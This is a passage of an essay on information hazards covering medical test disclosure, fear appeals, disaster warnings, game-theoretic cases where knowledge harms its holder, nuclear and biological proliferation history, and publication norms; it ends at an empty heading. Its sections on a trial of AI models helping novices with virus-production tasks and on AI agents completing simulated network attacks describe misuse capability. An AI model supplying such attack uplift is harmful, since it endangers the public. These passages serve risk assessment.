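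In *Ignorance, Information and Autonomy* (2001), the philosopher John Harris and the legal scholar Kirsty Keywood doubt that autonomy can support a right to ignorance, because people need information to run their own lives. Their argument is persuasive for BRCA1, where someone who refuses the result may lose the chance to prevent a cancer. It is much weaker for Huntington's. A person who has thought about the test, knows what it could tell them and decides to live without the answer is also running their own life. There is also a practical reason to let people wait, since a doctor can tell a patient later but can't take the news back.

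The harder cases involve relatives, because one person's result can reveal another's. If a man tests positive for Huntington's disease, and the only family history is through his mother's father, his mother must carry the gene too. The son may need the result to plan a family, while his mother may have spent 30 years choosing not to know. The son has the stronger case because he has a decision that depends on the answer, but that doesn't make the news any easier on his mother.

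### Fear with and without a remedy

Patients can decline a test, but public warnings reach people who never asked for them. Psychologists have studied these warnings mainly through "fear appeals", messages that use a threat to change behaviour. In the extended parallel process model, which Kim Witte proposed in 1992, people first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they judge whether the recommended response works and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to control the danger. Otherwise they control their fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or dismissing whoever raised it.

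The untested people with obvious signs of Huntington's fit this description well. The experimental evidence is more mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that frightening messages changed behaviour most when they came with a convincing response, and produced the most defensiveness when they didn't. *Threatening Communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that varied both the threat and the response and measured what people then did. In the few that qualified, a greater threat changed behaviour only when people had a response they believed in.

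The largest of these reviews gives less support to the model's prediction that warnings backfire when people see no way to protect themselves. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people in total. Fear appeals had a modest positive effect, about 0.29 of a standard deviation on attitudes, intentions and behaviour taken together. The effect was roughly twice as large when the message told people that they could protect themselves and how. Messages that left this out still had a small positive effect, and the review found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

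That result is weaker evidence about inescapable dangers than it looks, because the experiments mostly varied what people were told about their options and seldom removed the options. For example, a smoker shown a picture of a diseased lung, with no advice on quitting, can still quit.

### Minutes of warning, and somewhere to go

People's options for escape vary between disasters, though never in a controlled way. *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2008) compared tornadoes in the United States between 1986 and 2002. Warnings reduced injuries, by more than 40% at some lead times. Deaths fell as lead time rose to about 15 minutes. Longer lead times were associated with more deaths than no warning, but this finding depended on five very deadly tornadoes, so it is poor evidence that long lead times do harm. Fifteen minutes may be enough for most people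 to reach a basement or an inner room.

A tornado warning is less useful to someone with no basement. Mobile homes make up fewer than one in ten American homes, but they accounted for more than 40% of tornado deaths between 1985 and 2007. A family in a mobile home may hear the same siren as their neighbours but have nowhere nearby that would withstand the wind. False alarms also do harm that measures of distress would miss. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter found that deaths and injuries were higher in areas with more false alarms, presumably because people there had learned to take sirens less seriously.

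Bangladesh shows the difference that refuge makes on a much larger scale. In November 1970, a cyclone's storm surge flooded the low islands and coast of what was then East Pakistan, killing at least 300,000 people. By later accounts, most people had heard that a storm was coming, but only about 1% took refuge in strong buildings, which were scarce. A cyclone in 1991 killed about 138,000 people, while Cyclone Sidr, which was of comparable strength, killed about 3,400 in 2007.

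The fall in Bangladesh's cyclone deaths between 1970 and 2007 can't be credited to shelters or warnings alone. Over that period the country built two thousand or more raised concrete shelters, but it also improved its forecasts, trained tens of thousands of volunteers to carry warnings from house to house, and strengthened its coastal embankments. The path of Cyclone Sidr in 2007 also helped. Paul (2009), in *Why Relatively Fewer People Died?*, notes that it came ashore near the Sundarbans mangrove forest, which absorbed some of the surge.

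A comparison within a single storm removes most of those differences. Bern and colleagues surveyed 1,123 people from 45 clusters of houses after the 1991 cyclone (*Risk Factors for Mortality in the Bangladesh Cyclone of 1991*, 1993). Nearly 22% of those who did not reach a brick or concrete building died, while everyone who reached one survived. The survey was not a random sample, and people who got to shelter may have been stronger or lived closer to it, but such a wide gap is hard to explain unless the buildings protected people.

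The warning didn't help the people who couldn't reach a building, but the harm came from the sea. The medical trials also suggest that, on average, a warning people can't use is closer to worthless than to dangerous. The claim is right that people gain more from a warning when they can act on it, but it overstates the lasting distress of those who can't. The main reason for caution is that almost everyone in the medical studies had chosen to hear the news, while four out of five people at risk of Huntington's choose not to. Those people could react much worse if they were told anyway, and nobody has run that trial because it would be unethical.

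## Can information harm people because they are able to act on it?

Information may harm someone who could put it to good use, because another person expects her to use it and plans accordingly. Blackmailers, burglars and other drivers respond to what people know, unlike a cyclone, which takes the same path whether or not anyone on the coast has heard about it.

### Blackmail and the game of chicken

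Suppose a man has photographs that would ruin a politician, and he wants to blackmail her. As Bostrom points out, he can't do this until she believes he has them. Once his letter convinces her, he has power over her. She is also worth blackmailing only because she can act on the letter by giving him money or favours.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argues that a threat has to reach its target. A kidnapper can't expect a ransom if he can't contact the family. Schelling suggests that a law confining all the victim's friends and relatives might make kidnapping unprofitable, though he admits it may be impractical. But being out of reach helps only if the target is already unreachable when the threat is made. If a blackmailer has already arranged for a newspaper to print compromising photographs of a politician unless he cancels, she only loses her chance to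 stop him by leaving his letter unopened.

If a woman doesn't know that a blackmailer is threatening to publish photographs of her, she can't give in to the threat. Her ignorance protects her because he has nothing to gain from publishing them. It wouldn't protect her from a rival who meant to publish them anyway, and she would want to know about him in time to tell her family.

In the game of chicken, two drivers drive towards each other and the first to swerve loses, though each would rather lose than crash. Bostrom imagines a game theorist who plays in a blindfold. He can't see how close the other car is, so he can't rely on swerving at the last moment, and his opponent has to give way. A driver without a blindfold can save himself by swerving, and his opponent can exploit that. This is an example of the commitment hazard mentioned earlier. Schelling adds that ignorance is an advantage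 only if the other side fully appreciates it. The blindfold only makes a crash more likely if the other driver hasn't noticed it, and if both drivers wear one, they will probably crash.

Knowledge can also make someone a target. Stalin's second wife died in 1932, apparently by suicide, but officials attributed her death to appendicitis. Bostrom recounts that the people who found her body and knew the truth were in grave danger. The authorities later executed two doctors who had refused to sign the false death certificate, after a trial on supposedly unrelated charges. Such witnesses are in danger because they could tell others what they know.

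### News that arrives before the insurance

Information can harm people even when they have no enemy. Suppose two shopkeepers on opposite banks of a river know that exactly one of their shops will flood this autumn, with even odds. Each has 100, and the flood would destroy 64 of it. The value of money to each of them is its square root, so a given loss hurts more the poorer she is. If they agree to split the loss, each ends up with 68, which is worth about 8.25 to her.

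Now suppose that a forecaster announces which bank will flood before the two shopkeepers sign anything. The shopkeeper on the dry bank then has no reason to sign. She keeps 100, worth 10 to her, and the other is left with 36, worth 6. Before the announcement, each had an even chance of either outcome, so each could expect a value of 8 on average. Both would have paid the forecaster to keep quiet until they had signed.

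Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, found this effect in a model of people who trade claims to future harvests. He concluded that a community of people who dislike risk would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the outcome before trading began. Schlee (2001), in *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements*, gives conditions under which better information makes everyone who shares a risk worse off. Bostrom, who calls this an unveiling hazard, adds that insurance also redistributes money from the fortunate to the unfortunate. Selfish people join because they don't yet know which they will be.

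Hirshleifer's result assumes that people can't trade before the news comes out and can't do anything about the event itself. If they could trade beforehand, they would have no reason to pay to keep the news from coming out. If the forecast let the unlucky shopkeeper save more than about 6.2 of the 64 she would otherwise lose, both women would do better on average with the forecast than with the insurance. *The Two Faces of Information* models this trade-off, in which public information helps people protect themselves but makes it harder for them to share risk. The harm in Hirshleifer's result came from the lucky shopkeeper's freedom to refuse the deal once she knew she was safe, so the result doesn't count against the value of being able to move one's stock.

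### An attacker who expects the defender to know

In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) construct two games in which a well-informed adviser wants to help a defender but leaves her worse off. The adviser is an AI system, but any reliable informant would have the same effect.

Proposition 7 concerns private advice. The world is in one of two equally likely states, A or B. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess, and at the same time the attacker chooses between two moves, L and R. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

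| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| She declines | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| She guesses right | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| She guesses wrong | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the adviser, guessing is too risky because the defender would lose 10 half the time, so she declines no matter what the attacker does. Knowing this, he chooses R, which gives him 1 instead of 0, and she gets 3.

Now suppose the adviser privately tells her the state. A correct guess gives her 1 more than declining in either column, so she will guess. The attacker knows she has an adviser and expects this. L now gives him 1 and R gives him 0, so he switches to L, and her payoff falls from 3 to 2. Her knowledge raised her payoff by 1, but his response lowered it by 2. If he hadn't known she was informed, he would have stayed with R and she would have got 4. The attacker gets 1 with or without the adviser, so he doesn't benefit from her loss.

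She would like to promise to decline even when she knows the state. If he believed her, he would choose R and she would get 3 again. But if he chose R, she could get 4 by breaking the promise, and he knows that. The information therefore harms her only if the attacker knows she has it and she cannot commit to ignoring it.

The result also depends on what the attacker wants. L never leaves the defender better off than R does, so an attacker who cared only about hurting her would choose L anyway. The information would then raise her payoff from 1 to 2. This is why Mattsson and colleagues could not get their result in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. The result applies better to a thief seeking profit than to someone who only wants to destroy.

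### Why Good's theorem still holds

Good's theorem, that free information never lowers a lone rational agent's expected utility, still holds within each column of the table. Knowing the state raises the defender's payoff from 1 to 2 if the attacker chooses L, and from 3 to 4 if he chooses R. Her payoff falls only because the attacker switches from R to L when she is informed. Good's proof relies on the option of ignoring the information, but that wouldn't help her once he is choosing L, because declining to guess would get her only 1.

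*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) draws the same contrast using a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. In a game against nature, adding noise to a player's signal can never raise her expected utility, because nature, unlike a human opponent, doesn't adjust its moves to what she can see.

The game theorist Abraham Neyman (1991) argues in *The Positive Value of Information* that the usual description of such cases compares two different games, one with an informed player and one without. If both belong to a single larger game, a player whose information improves while everyone else's stays the same cannot be worse off in equilibrium.

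To extend Proposition 7, suppose there are many defenders, the adviser has informed a fraction q of them, and the attacker knows q but not which defenders are informed. His average payoff is then q from L and 1 − q from R. If fewer than half are informed, he chooses R, so informed defenders get 4 and the rest get 3. If more than half are informed, he chooses L, so informed defenders get 2 and the rest get 1. In both cases an informed defender does better than an uninformed one, as Neyman says. But once q passes one half, every defender gets 2 less than before, and the uninformed end up worst off. Neyman's argument is a good reason for any one defender to accept advice in secret, but it doesn't show that advising all of them is wise.

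### When strong defenders can prove their strength

In Proposition 8, the adviser speaks publicly. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker chooses a major attack, a minor attack or none. The defender's payoff again comes first.

| | No attack | Minor attack | Major attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is weak | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | −10, 3 |
| She is strong | 3, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, −2 |

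If the attacker can't tell whether the defender is strong or weak, he expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from doing nothing. He chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2 in either case.

Now suppose the adviser knows whether the defender is strong or weak and can prove it. If she is strong, the adviser will reveal it, because the attacker will then leave her alone and she will get 3. The attacker can therefore infer from the adviser's silence that she is weak, and he launches a major attack that costs her 10. Her average payoff is (3 − 10)/2, or −3.5, compared with 2 when there was no adviser. The adviser can't protect a weak defender, since staying silent and revealing her weakness both lead to the same attack.

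Keeping quiet about everyone would be better on average, but the adviser has a reason to speak whenever the defender is strong. The same table shows how much weak defenders can gain from secrecy. If more than two thirds of defenders were strong and the attacker couldn't tell which ones, his best choice would be to attack nobody.

Something similar has happened with Lojack, a hidden radio device that lets the police track a stolen car. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car showed whether it had one. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt found that car theft fell sharply in central cities where Lojack was available. Only about 2% of cars had the device, but thieves had to assume that any car might have it, so owners without one benefited too.

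In Mexico, Ford fitted Lojack trackers to particular models in some states and advertised which cars had them. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, a working paper by Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), estimates that thefts of those cars fell by about 55%. But thefts of unprotected cars rose in neighbouring states, especially for the same models, and offset most of that reduction. Thefts of unprotected cars in the states with Lojack showed no clear change.

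Information about guns had a similar effect in Memphis. In December 2008 a local newspaper published a searchable online database of people with permits to carry handguns. *Guns, Privacy, and Crime* (Acquisti and Tucker, 2022) found that after the database received publicity, burglaries fell in areas with more permits and rose in areas with fewer. Burglars presumably used it to work out where residents were less likely to be armed.

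These cases are weaker counterexamples to the two-way claim than Proposition 7. The weak defenders, the owners of unprotected cars and the households in areas with few permits all suffered because attackers learned something, a hazard the claim already covers. But the danger would be easy to overlook, because the news was about how well some people could defend themselves and contained no method of attack.

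Proposition 7 does require a change to the claim. Being able to act on information doesn't make it protective if an adversary can predict how the holder will use it and respond in a way that harms her more than the information helps. It is unclear how often this matters, because Mattsson and colleagues chose their payoffs to prove that such games exist. If choosing L instead of R reduced the defender's payoff by 0.5 rather than 2, she would still gain 0.5 from the advice.

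### Hiding who knows, and committing in advance

One remedy is to keep the attacker from learning who is informed. In Proposition 7 this works better than refusing the advice, since a secretly informed defender gets 4. But the secret is hard to keep once advice is widely available. If most defenders are known to consult the same adviser, the attacker can assume that any particular defender did, as he does in the extended game when more than half are informed.

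A commitment has to be visible to deter a threat. Schelling's examples are time locks on bank vaults and trucks with signs saying that the driver has no control over the alarm and locks. A robber gains nothing by threatening a driver who cannot open the truck. These devices protect people by taking away their ability to act, and they have to be in place before the threat arrives. However, a time lock also stops a bank manager who has a good reason to open the vault at night.

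In both of Mattsson and colleagues' games, an adviser who could commit beforehand to revealing nothing would restore the original payoffs, 3 in the first and 2 in the second. In the second game, this commitment would be hard to keep because every strong defender would be better off if the adviser made an exception for her.

It would be cheaper for the two shopkeepers to sign their agreement before the forecast and then listen to it. The contract would already settle who pays, and the one whose shop is about to flood could still move her stock. But she may not hurry, because her neighbour will pay for half of whatever she loses.

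## What does an attacker need besides the information?

A burglar in Memphis who looked up which streets had few gun permits needed little else to act on that information. Someone who learns how a nuclear or biological weapon works needs much more. They have to get materials, which may be scarce or guarded, and find people with the practical skill to work with them. They also need an organisation that can pay and direct those people, time to fail and try again, and a way to keep the police or foreign governments from noticing and stopping them.

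An attacker must complete every one of these steps to succeed. The chance of success is therefore the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. In the following invented example, a small group and a medium-sized state want the same weapon.

| Chance of | Small group | Medium-sized state |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a design that works | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Getting the materials | 0.05 | 0.9 |
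| Doing the skilled work | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Holding the organisation together | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Finishing before anyone stops them | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The group has a 0.05% chance of success and the state has about a 12% chance. If someone publishes a working design, the first row becomes 1 for both, which raises the group's chance to 0.25% and the state's to about 58%. Each is now five times as likely to succeed, but the design adds only 0.2 percentage points to the group's chance and about 47 to the state's. The danger of a fivefold uplift therefore depends on how likely the attacker was to succeed without it.

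### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the United States, set out to learn how hard it was to design one. American officials worried that an unknown number of countries, hence "Nth," would soon build a bomb. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes how the laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a "credible" nuclear explosive from unclassified literature alone. They had just finished doctorates on subjects such as liquid helium and knew nothing about weapons. The laboratory kept them apart from its own designers and made the two groups communicate in writing, so that nobody could give anything away through a facial expression.

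David Dobson and David Pipkorn started work on the Nth Country Experiment half time in 1964. Robert Selden joined full time a year later. He replaced Pipkorn, who left for other work, according to the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Nth Country Experiment* (2025). By the end of 1966 the project had taken about three person-years, almost half of it spent on writing up. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) reports that they learned their device would have had as much explosive force as the Hiroshima bomb if anyone had built and tested it.

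The physicists had some help that a new nuclear power might lack. They knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, had called "the big secret". This is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, and the whole world had been exposed to it by 1964. The laboratory's staff also carried out the calculations and experiments they asked for, but volunteered nothing, even when a request was heading in the wrong direction.

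The experiment left out most of the work that follows a design. Dobson and colleagues explain that the laboratory deliberately excluded the production of nuclear material, engineering and fabrication. Burr thinks the most significant barrier is still access to fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that explodes. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) points out that only five more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the project began. That count is a poor measure of the barrier, because many countries that could probably have made fissile material chose not to. But the experiment is good evidence that keeping the design secret would not by itself stop a country with a few capable physicists and some computing power.

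When the US Energy Department partly declassified the laboratory's summary of the experiment in 1995, it removed the list of publications the physicists had read. Each publication was unclassified, so the department was in effect treating the list itself as an attention hazard.

### The H-bomb article

In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only public sources. The government asked a federal court to block publication, and in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren did.

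Warren accepted that the article was probably not a "do-it-yourself" guide, since anyone who wants a hydrogen bomb needs a large, sophisticated industry and a team of resourceful scientists. He thought it could still help a medium-sized nation develop one faster by helping it avoid blind alleys. As an example of a blind alley, he described French physicists in the late 1930s who left an elementary point out of an equation. No nuclear physicist noticed the omission for about a year. He also rejected the argument that the article was harmless if its facts were already public, because Morland had needed skill to pick out the relevant facts and ask the right questions, and his readers would not have to repeat that work.

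*The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* (Morland, 2002) contains private letters in which two physicists argued about who could have used the article. Hans Bethe, who had supported the government in court, wasn't much worried about West Germany or Japan, whose scientists might well work out the principle but whose governments had decided against nuclear weapons. He worried more about a second tier of industrial countries, especially South Africa and Argentina and to a lesser degree India and Brazil. He thought their scientists were competent but perhaps not quite good enough to get the main idea on their own. If he was right, the article would have helped these countries most.

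Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at Livermore, replied that scientists in several countries already understood the principle. In his view, the supply of fissile material was the only real limit on the spread of nuclear weapons, and the illusion of secrecy distracted governments from controlling it. The two men mostly agreed about what each public document contained, but disagreed about how likely it was that anyone abroad would collect and combine the documents.

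Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts that seven newspapers printed a letter in which other physicists identified published sources for the secret. The government then gave up the injunction, and the magazine ran the article that November. Of the four countries Bethe named, only India has since claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb, in 1998. The article doesn't seem to have done the damage he feared, but this is weak evidence about how useful it was, because governments decide whether to build such weapons mainly for political reasons.

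### Tacit knowledge

Kidder's view leaves out a second obstacle, tacit knowledge, which people have not put into words and perhaps cannot. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, couldn't write instructions that would enable someone else to ride one. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to building nuclear weapons. They say that if a generation of designers died without training successors, rebuilding the bomb would be more like reinventing it than copying it.

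The best-known example from this research is the first Soviet bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article on the research, describes how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. Soviet designers simply tried to copy it. They were among the best physicists in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. British scientists also tried to copy it and took even longer, although several of them had worked on the original.

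These comparisons don't isolate tacit knowledge, because both countries also had to produce their own plutonium, in the Soviet case after a devastating war. The early history of Livermore isolates it better. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, notes that Livermore's designers had access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first bombs, but their first two tests still failed. One explosion didn't knock down the tower that held the device. The new laboratory was deliberately trying unfamiliar designs and materials, which could also explain the failures. They are still a reason for caution about the Nth Country Experiment, because nobody ever built that design, and the laboratory's experts judged it only on paper.

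Tacit knowledge usually spreads when the people who have it move. Dennis describes how physicists in the 1930s often couldn't build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, from the published papers and had to hire someone who had worked on the original at Berkeley. An attacker can also hire someone with experience, as Dennis thinks Iran did when it apparently brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist. He concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a determined state. It does make early failures more likely and the programme slower and more expensive, which gives other governments time to respond.

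### Aum Shinrikyo and the state programmes

Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese cult, had many resources that small groups normally lack. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), it had tens of thousands of followers, actively recruited scientists, and could draw on hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the crowded Tokyo subway, killing 13 people, injuring many more, and causing panic. This was far less harm than the cult's resources might have led people to expect.

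The biological weapons programme of the cult Aum Shinrikyo failed (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his colleagues interviewed cult members, some of them on death row, to find out why, and *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) sets out the difficulties the cult met. The cult did better with chemical weapons, though it had the same money and freedom to operate. Danzig's explanation is that a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Published information may therefore be more hazardous in fields where written instructions convey more of the skill, even when the possible damage is similar.

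States have also struggled to develop biological weapons. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2014) draws on interviews with scientists from the former American and Soviet programmes. It finds that such programmes were slow and expensive and rarely achieved the results their sponsors expected, however much they spent. According to a summary by George Mason University (2024), where Ben Ouagrham-Gormley teaches, she attributes much of the difficulty to how scientists share their methods and learn from one another. Secrecy can make that harder, because scientists kept in separate buildings to prevent leaks cannot see how a colleague got an experiment to work.

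These cases are few, and the people who studied them chose programmes that governments or the police eventually uncovered. They also date from a time when a beginner who got stuck had to find a book or another person to ask.

### A trial with novices and AI models

An AI model might supply some of the missing skill, because it can answer questions about a problem when the user runs into it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of the time, and 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' filters for dangerous biology questions were switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They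 had safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with was harmless.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

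The AI group did better on some other measures. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they took about six fewer days on average. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results, they then pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are also compatible with AI having no effect or making success about a quarter less likely.

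The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. With the rates they got, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It is therefore poor evidence that AI made no difference, although it counts against a very large effect.

The participants' experience may explain why the models didn't help more. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to handle a flask. The models often gave wrong answers in the DNA task, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices couldn't tell which answers were wrong. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

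The researchers running the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks. An attacker would have to arrange all of this themselves and keep it hidden. But participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, which an attacker could do. We also can't tell from the results how much AI would help a trained biologist, who could spot a wrong answer and ask a better question.

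The trial also cannot show what later models would do. Participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them are changing. No one seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with the models of 2026, so the best evidence on novices is more than a year behind the technology.

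### When software can carry out the attack

Someone who knows how to carry out a cyber attack may need relatively little else. The attacker needs a computer and a connection rather than guarded materials, and does the skilled work by typing commands. An AI agent, a system that can take a series of actions towards a goal, can type those commands itself. It can supply both the knowledge and the execution, and its user may not need to understand either. An agent can also work through the night, and many copies can run at once, which replaces some of the time and organisation that a human team would need.

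The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated company network to test how much of a cyberattack AI models can carry out. A full attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking control of it, and would take a human expert more than ten hours. With the same amount of computing, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered first to software defenders through Project Glasswing, completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts.

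The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The test therefore shows that an agent can supply the skill and persistence for a long attack, but not whether it could avoid detection by a well-defended company. Many organisations are not well defended, though, and an attacker who can launch thousands of attempts needs only a few to succeed.

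For such attacks, a developer's decision about who may use a model is a decision about capacity to act as well as about information.

### When the obstacles fall

There is good reason to think that the practical obstacles in biology are also lower than the historical cases suggest. In the Hong trial, more than half of the novices who had only the internet learned to grow cells, a skill beginners had been expected to need a mentor for. Tacit knowledge can also be built into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. Even MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude nuclear device fairly quickly.

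Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that new technology removes the barrier, because new tools create new problems that take new expertise to solve. That was true of the AI models in the Hong trial, whose users had to learn how to question them and when to distrust them. Her argument is less convincing as a prediction. PCR machines also take some training, but far less than doing PCR once did. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a favourable review of her book, agrees that developing biological weapons is not easy or cheap, but adds "given current technology".

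AI developers have been unwilling to rely on the barrier. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out the models giving novices meaningful help to develop biological weapons. This is weaker than a finding that the models would help. Such tests often measure what a model knows, and the Hong trial showed how little of that knowledge a beginner may be able to use in practice. But the trial was too small to rule out meaningful help either, so the companies' caution was reasonable.

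If the obstacles do fall, information that is already public will become more dangerous. In the example at the start of this section, the published design added 0.2 percentage points to the small group's chance of success. Suppose that 20 years later, suppliers sell the materials freely and machines do most of the skilled work, so the group's chance of completing each of those two steps rises to 0.8. With the other figures unchanged, the design would raise the group's chance of success from 3.2% to 16%, an increase of nearly 13 percentage points.

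A dangerous method that nobody can use yet may become usable later, so publishing it is risky. Scientists and journals that restrict what biology papers reveal have to guess who will be able to use a method years from now, and they can't take back what was published if they guess wrong. Once the information is public, governments can still control materials, watch for suspicious purchases and limit access to the tools that supply the skill, but those may be the only obstacles left to strengthen.

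## When attackers and defenders learn the same thing, who gains more?

Publishing a dangerous finding informs people who could defend against it as well as people who could attack with it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a framework for judging which side gains more. They borrow the term "offense-defense balance" from international relations, where it means how easy it is to attack compared with defending, and apply it to a piece of knowledge.

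### What decides which side gains

Publication doesn't help an attacker who would have discovered the same thing himself or heard it from another attacker. Researchers often add that a rival team will soon publish the same result, but Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is good advice for a journal, which can set a rule for many teams, but it is less convincing for a researcher who knows that a rival's paper will appear next week.

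An attacker also has to be able to understand and apply the knowledge. The attackers who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Which attackers these are depends on what researchers release. An insight that only a handful of scientists could have had helps even very able attackers. Computer code helps less skilled ones, and a trained AI model helps people who couldn't afford to train their own. Knowledge meant for defence can help attackers too. For example, the design of a detector shows them what to avoid.

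The same questions apply to defenders. An alarm is redundant if they already know about the danger, and useless if they can't understand it. But defenders also need a solution, so the framework adds three more factors:

- Effort: how many more people or organisations will work on a solution once they know about the problem.
- Existence: whether an effective solution is possible. A small change can remove some weaknesses, while others are part of how the system works.
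- Spread: how quickly and cheaply the solution reaches everyone who needs it. The owner of a website can fix it for all visitors at once, but a better lock protects only the people who fit one.

A simple calculation shows how these factors trade off. Suppose publication multiplies the number of attacks by m. It also leads defenders to protect a share s of the targets, with a fix that stops a share e of the attacks on them. If attackers choose targets at random, the harm becomes

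m(1 − se)

times what it was before. With invented numbers, if attacks triple and a perfect fix reaches 90% of targets, harm falls to 0.3 of its old level. If attacks triple and the fix stops only half of them and reaches 40% of targets, harm rises to 2.4 times its old level. But if attackers already knew the method, so that m is 1, even the weak fix reduces harm to 0.8. The formula flatters the defenders when attackers can tell which targets lack the fix, as car thieves in Mexico could.

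### Why software's openness may not suit AI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews and news. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics used arguments from the same field. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, to study the threat, and later released it in full. They argued that malicious actors could easily build their own, that defenders have to know an attack to prepare for it, and that secrecy is a poor form of security.

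Shevlane and Dafoe think these arguments work for software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely and reaches many users through automatic updates. Software flaws are also plentiful and fairly easy to find, so attackers may well find them on their own.

The case for openness is much weaker when defenders have no patch. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys. He said that only giving up master keys would fully solve the problem, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

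Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often resembles the master-key problem. Because AI can imitate people, its misuse tends to exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice. These habits are useful, and no software update can change them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out the other benefits of open science, so publishing might still be right in some of those cases.

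### A software bug and a cloned voice

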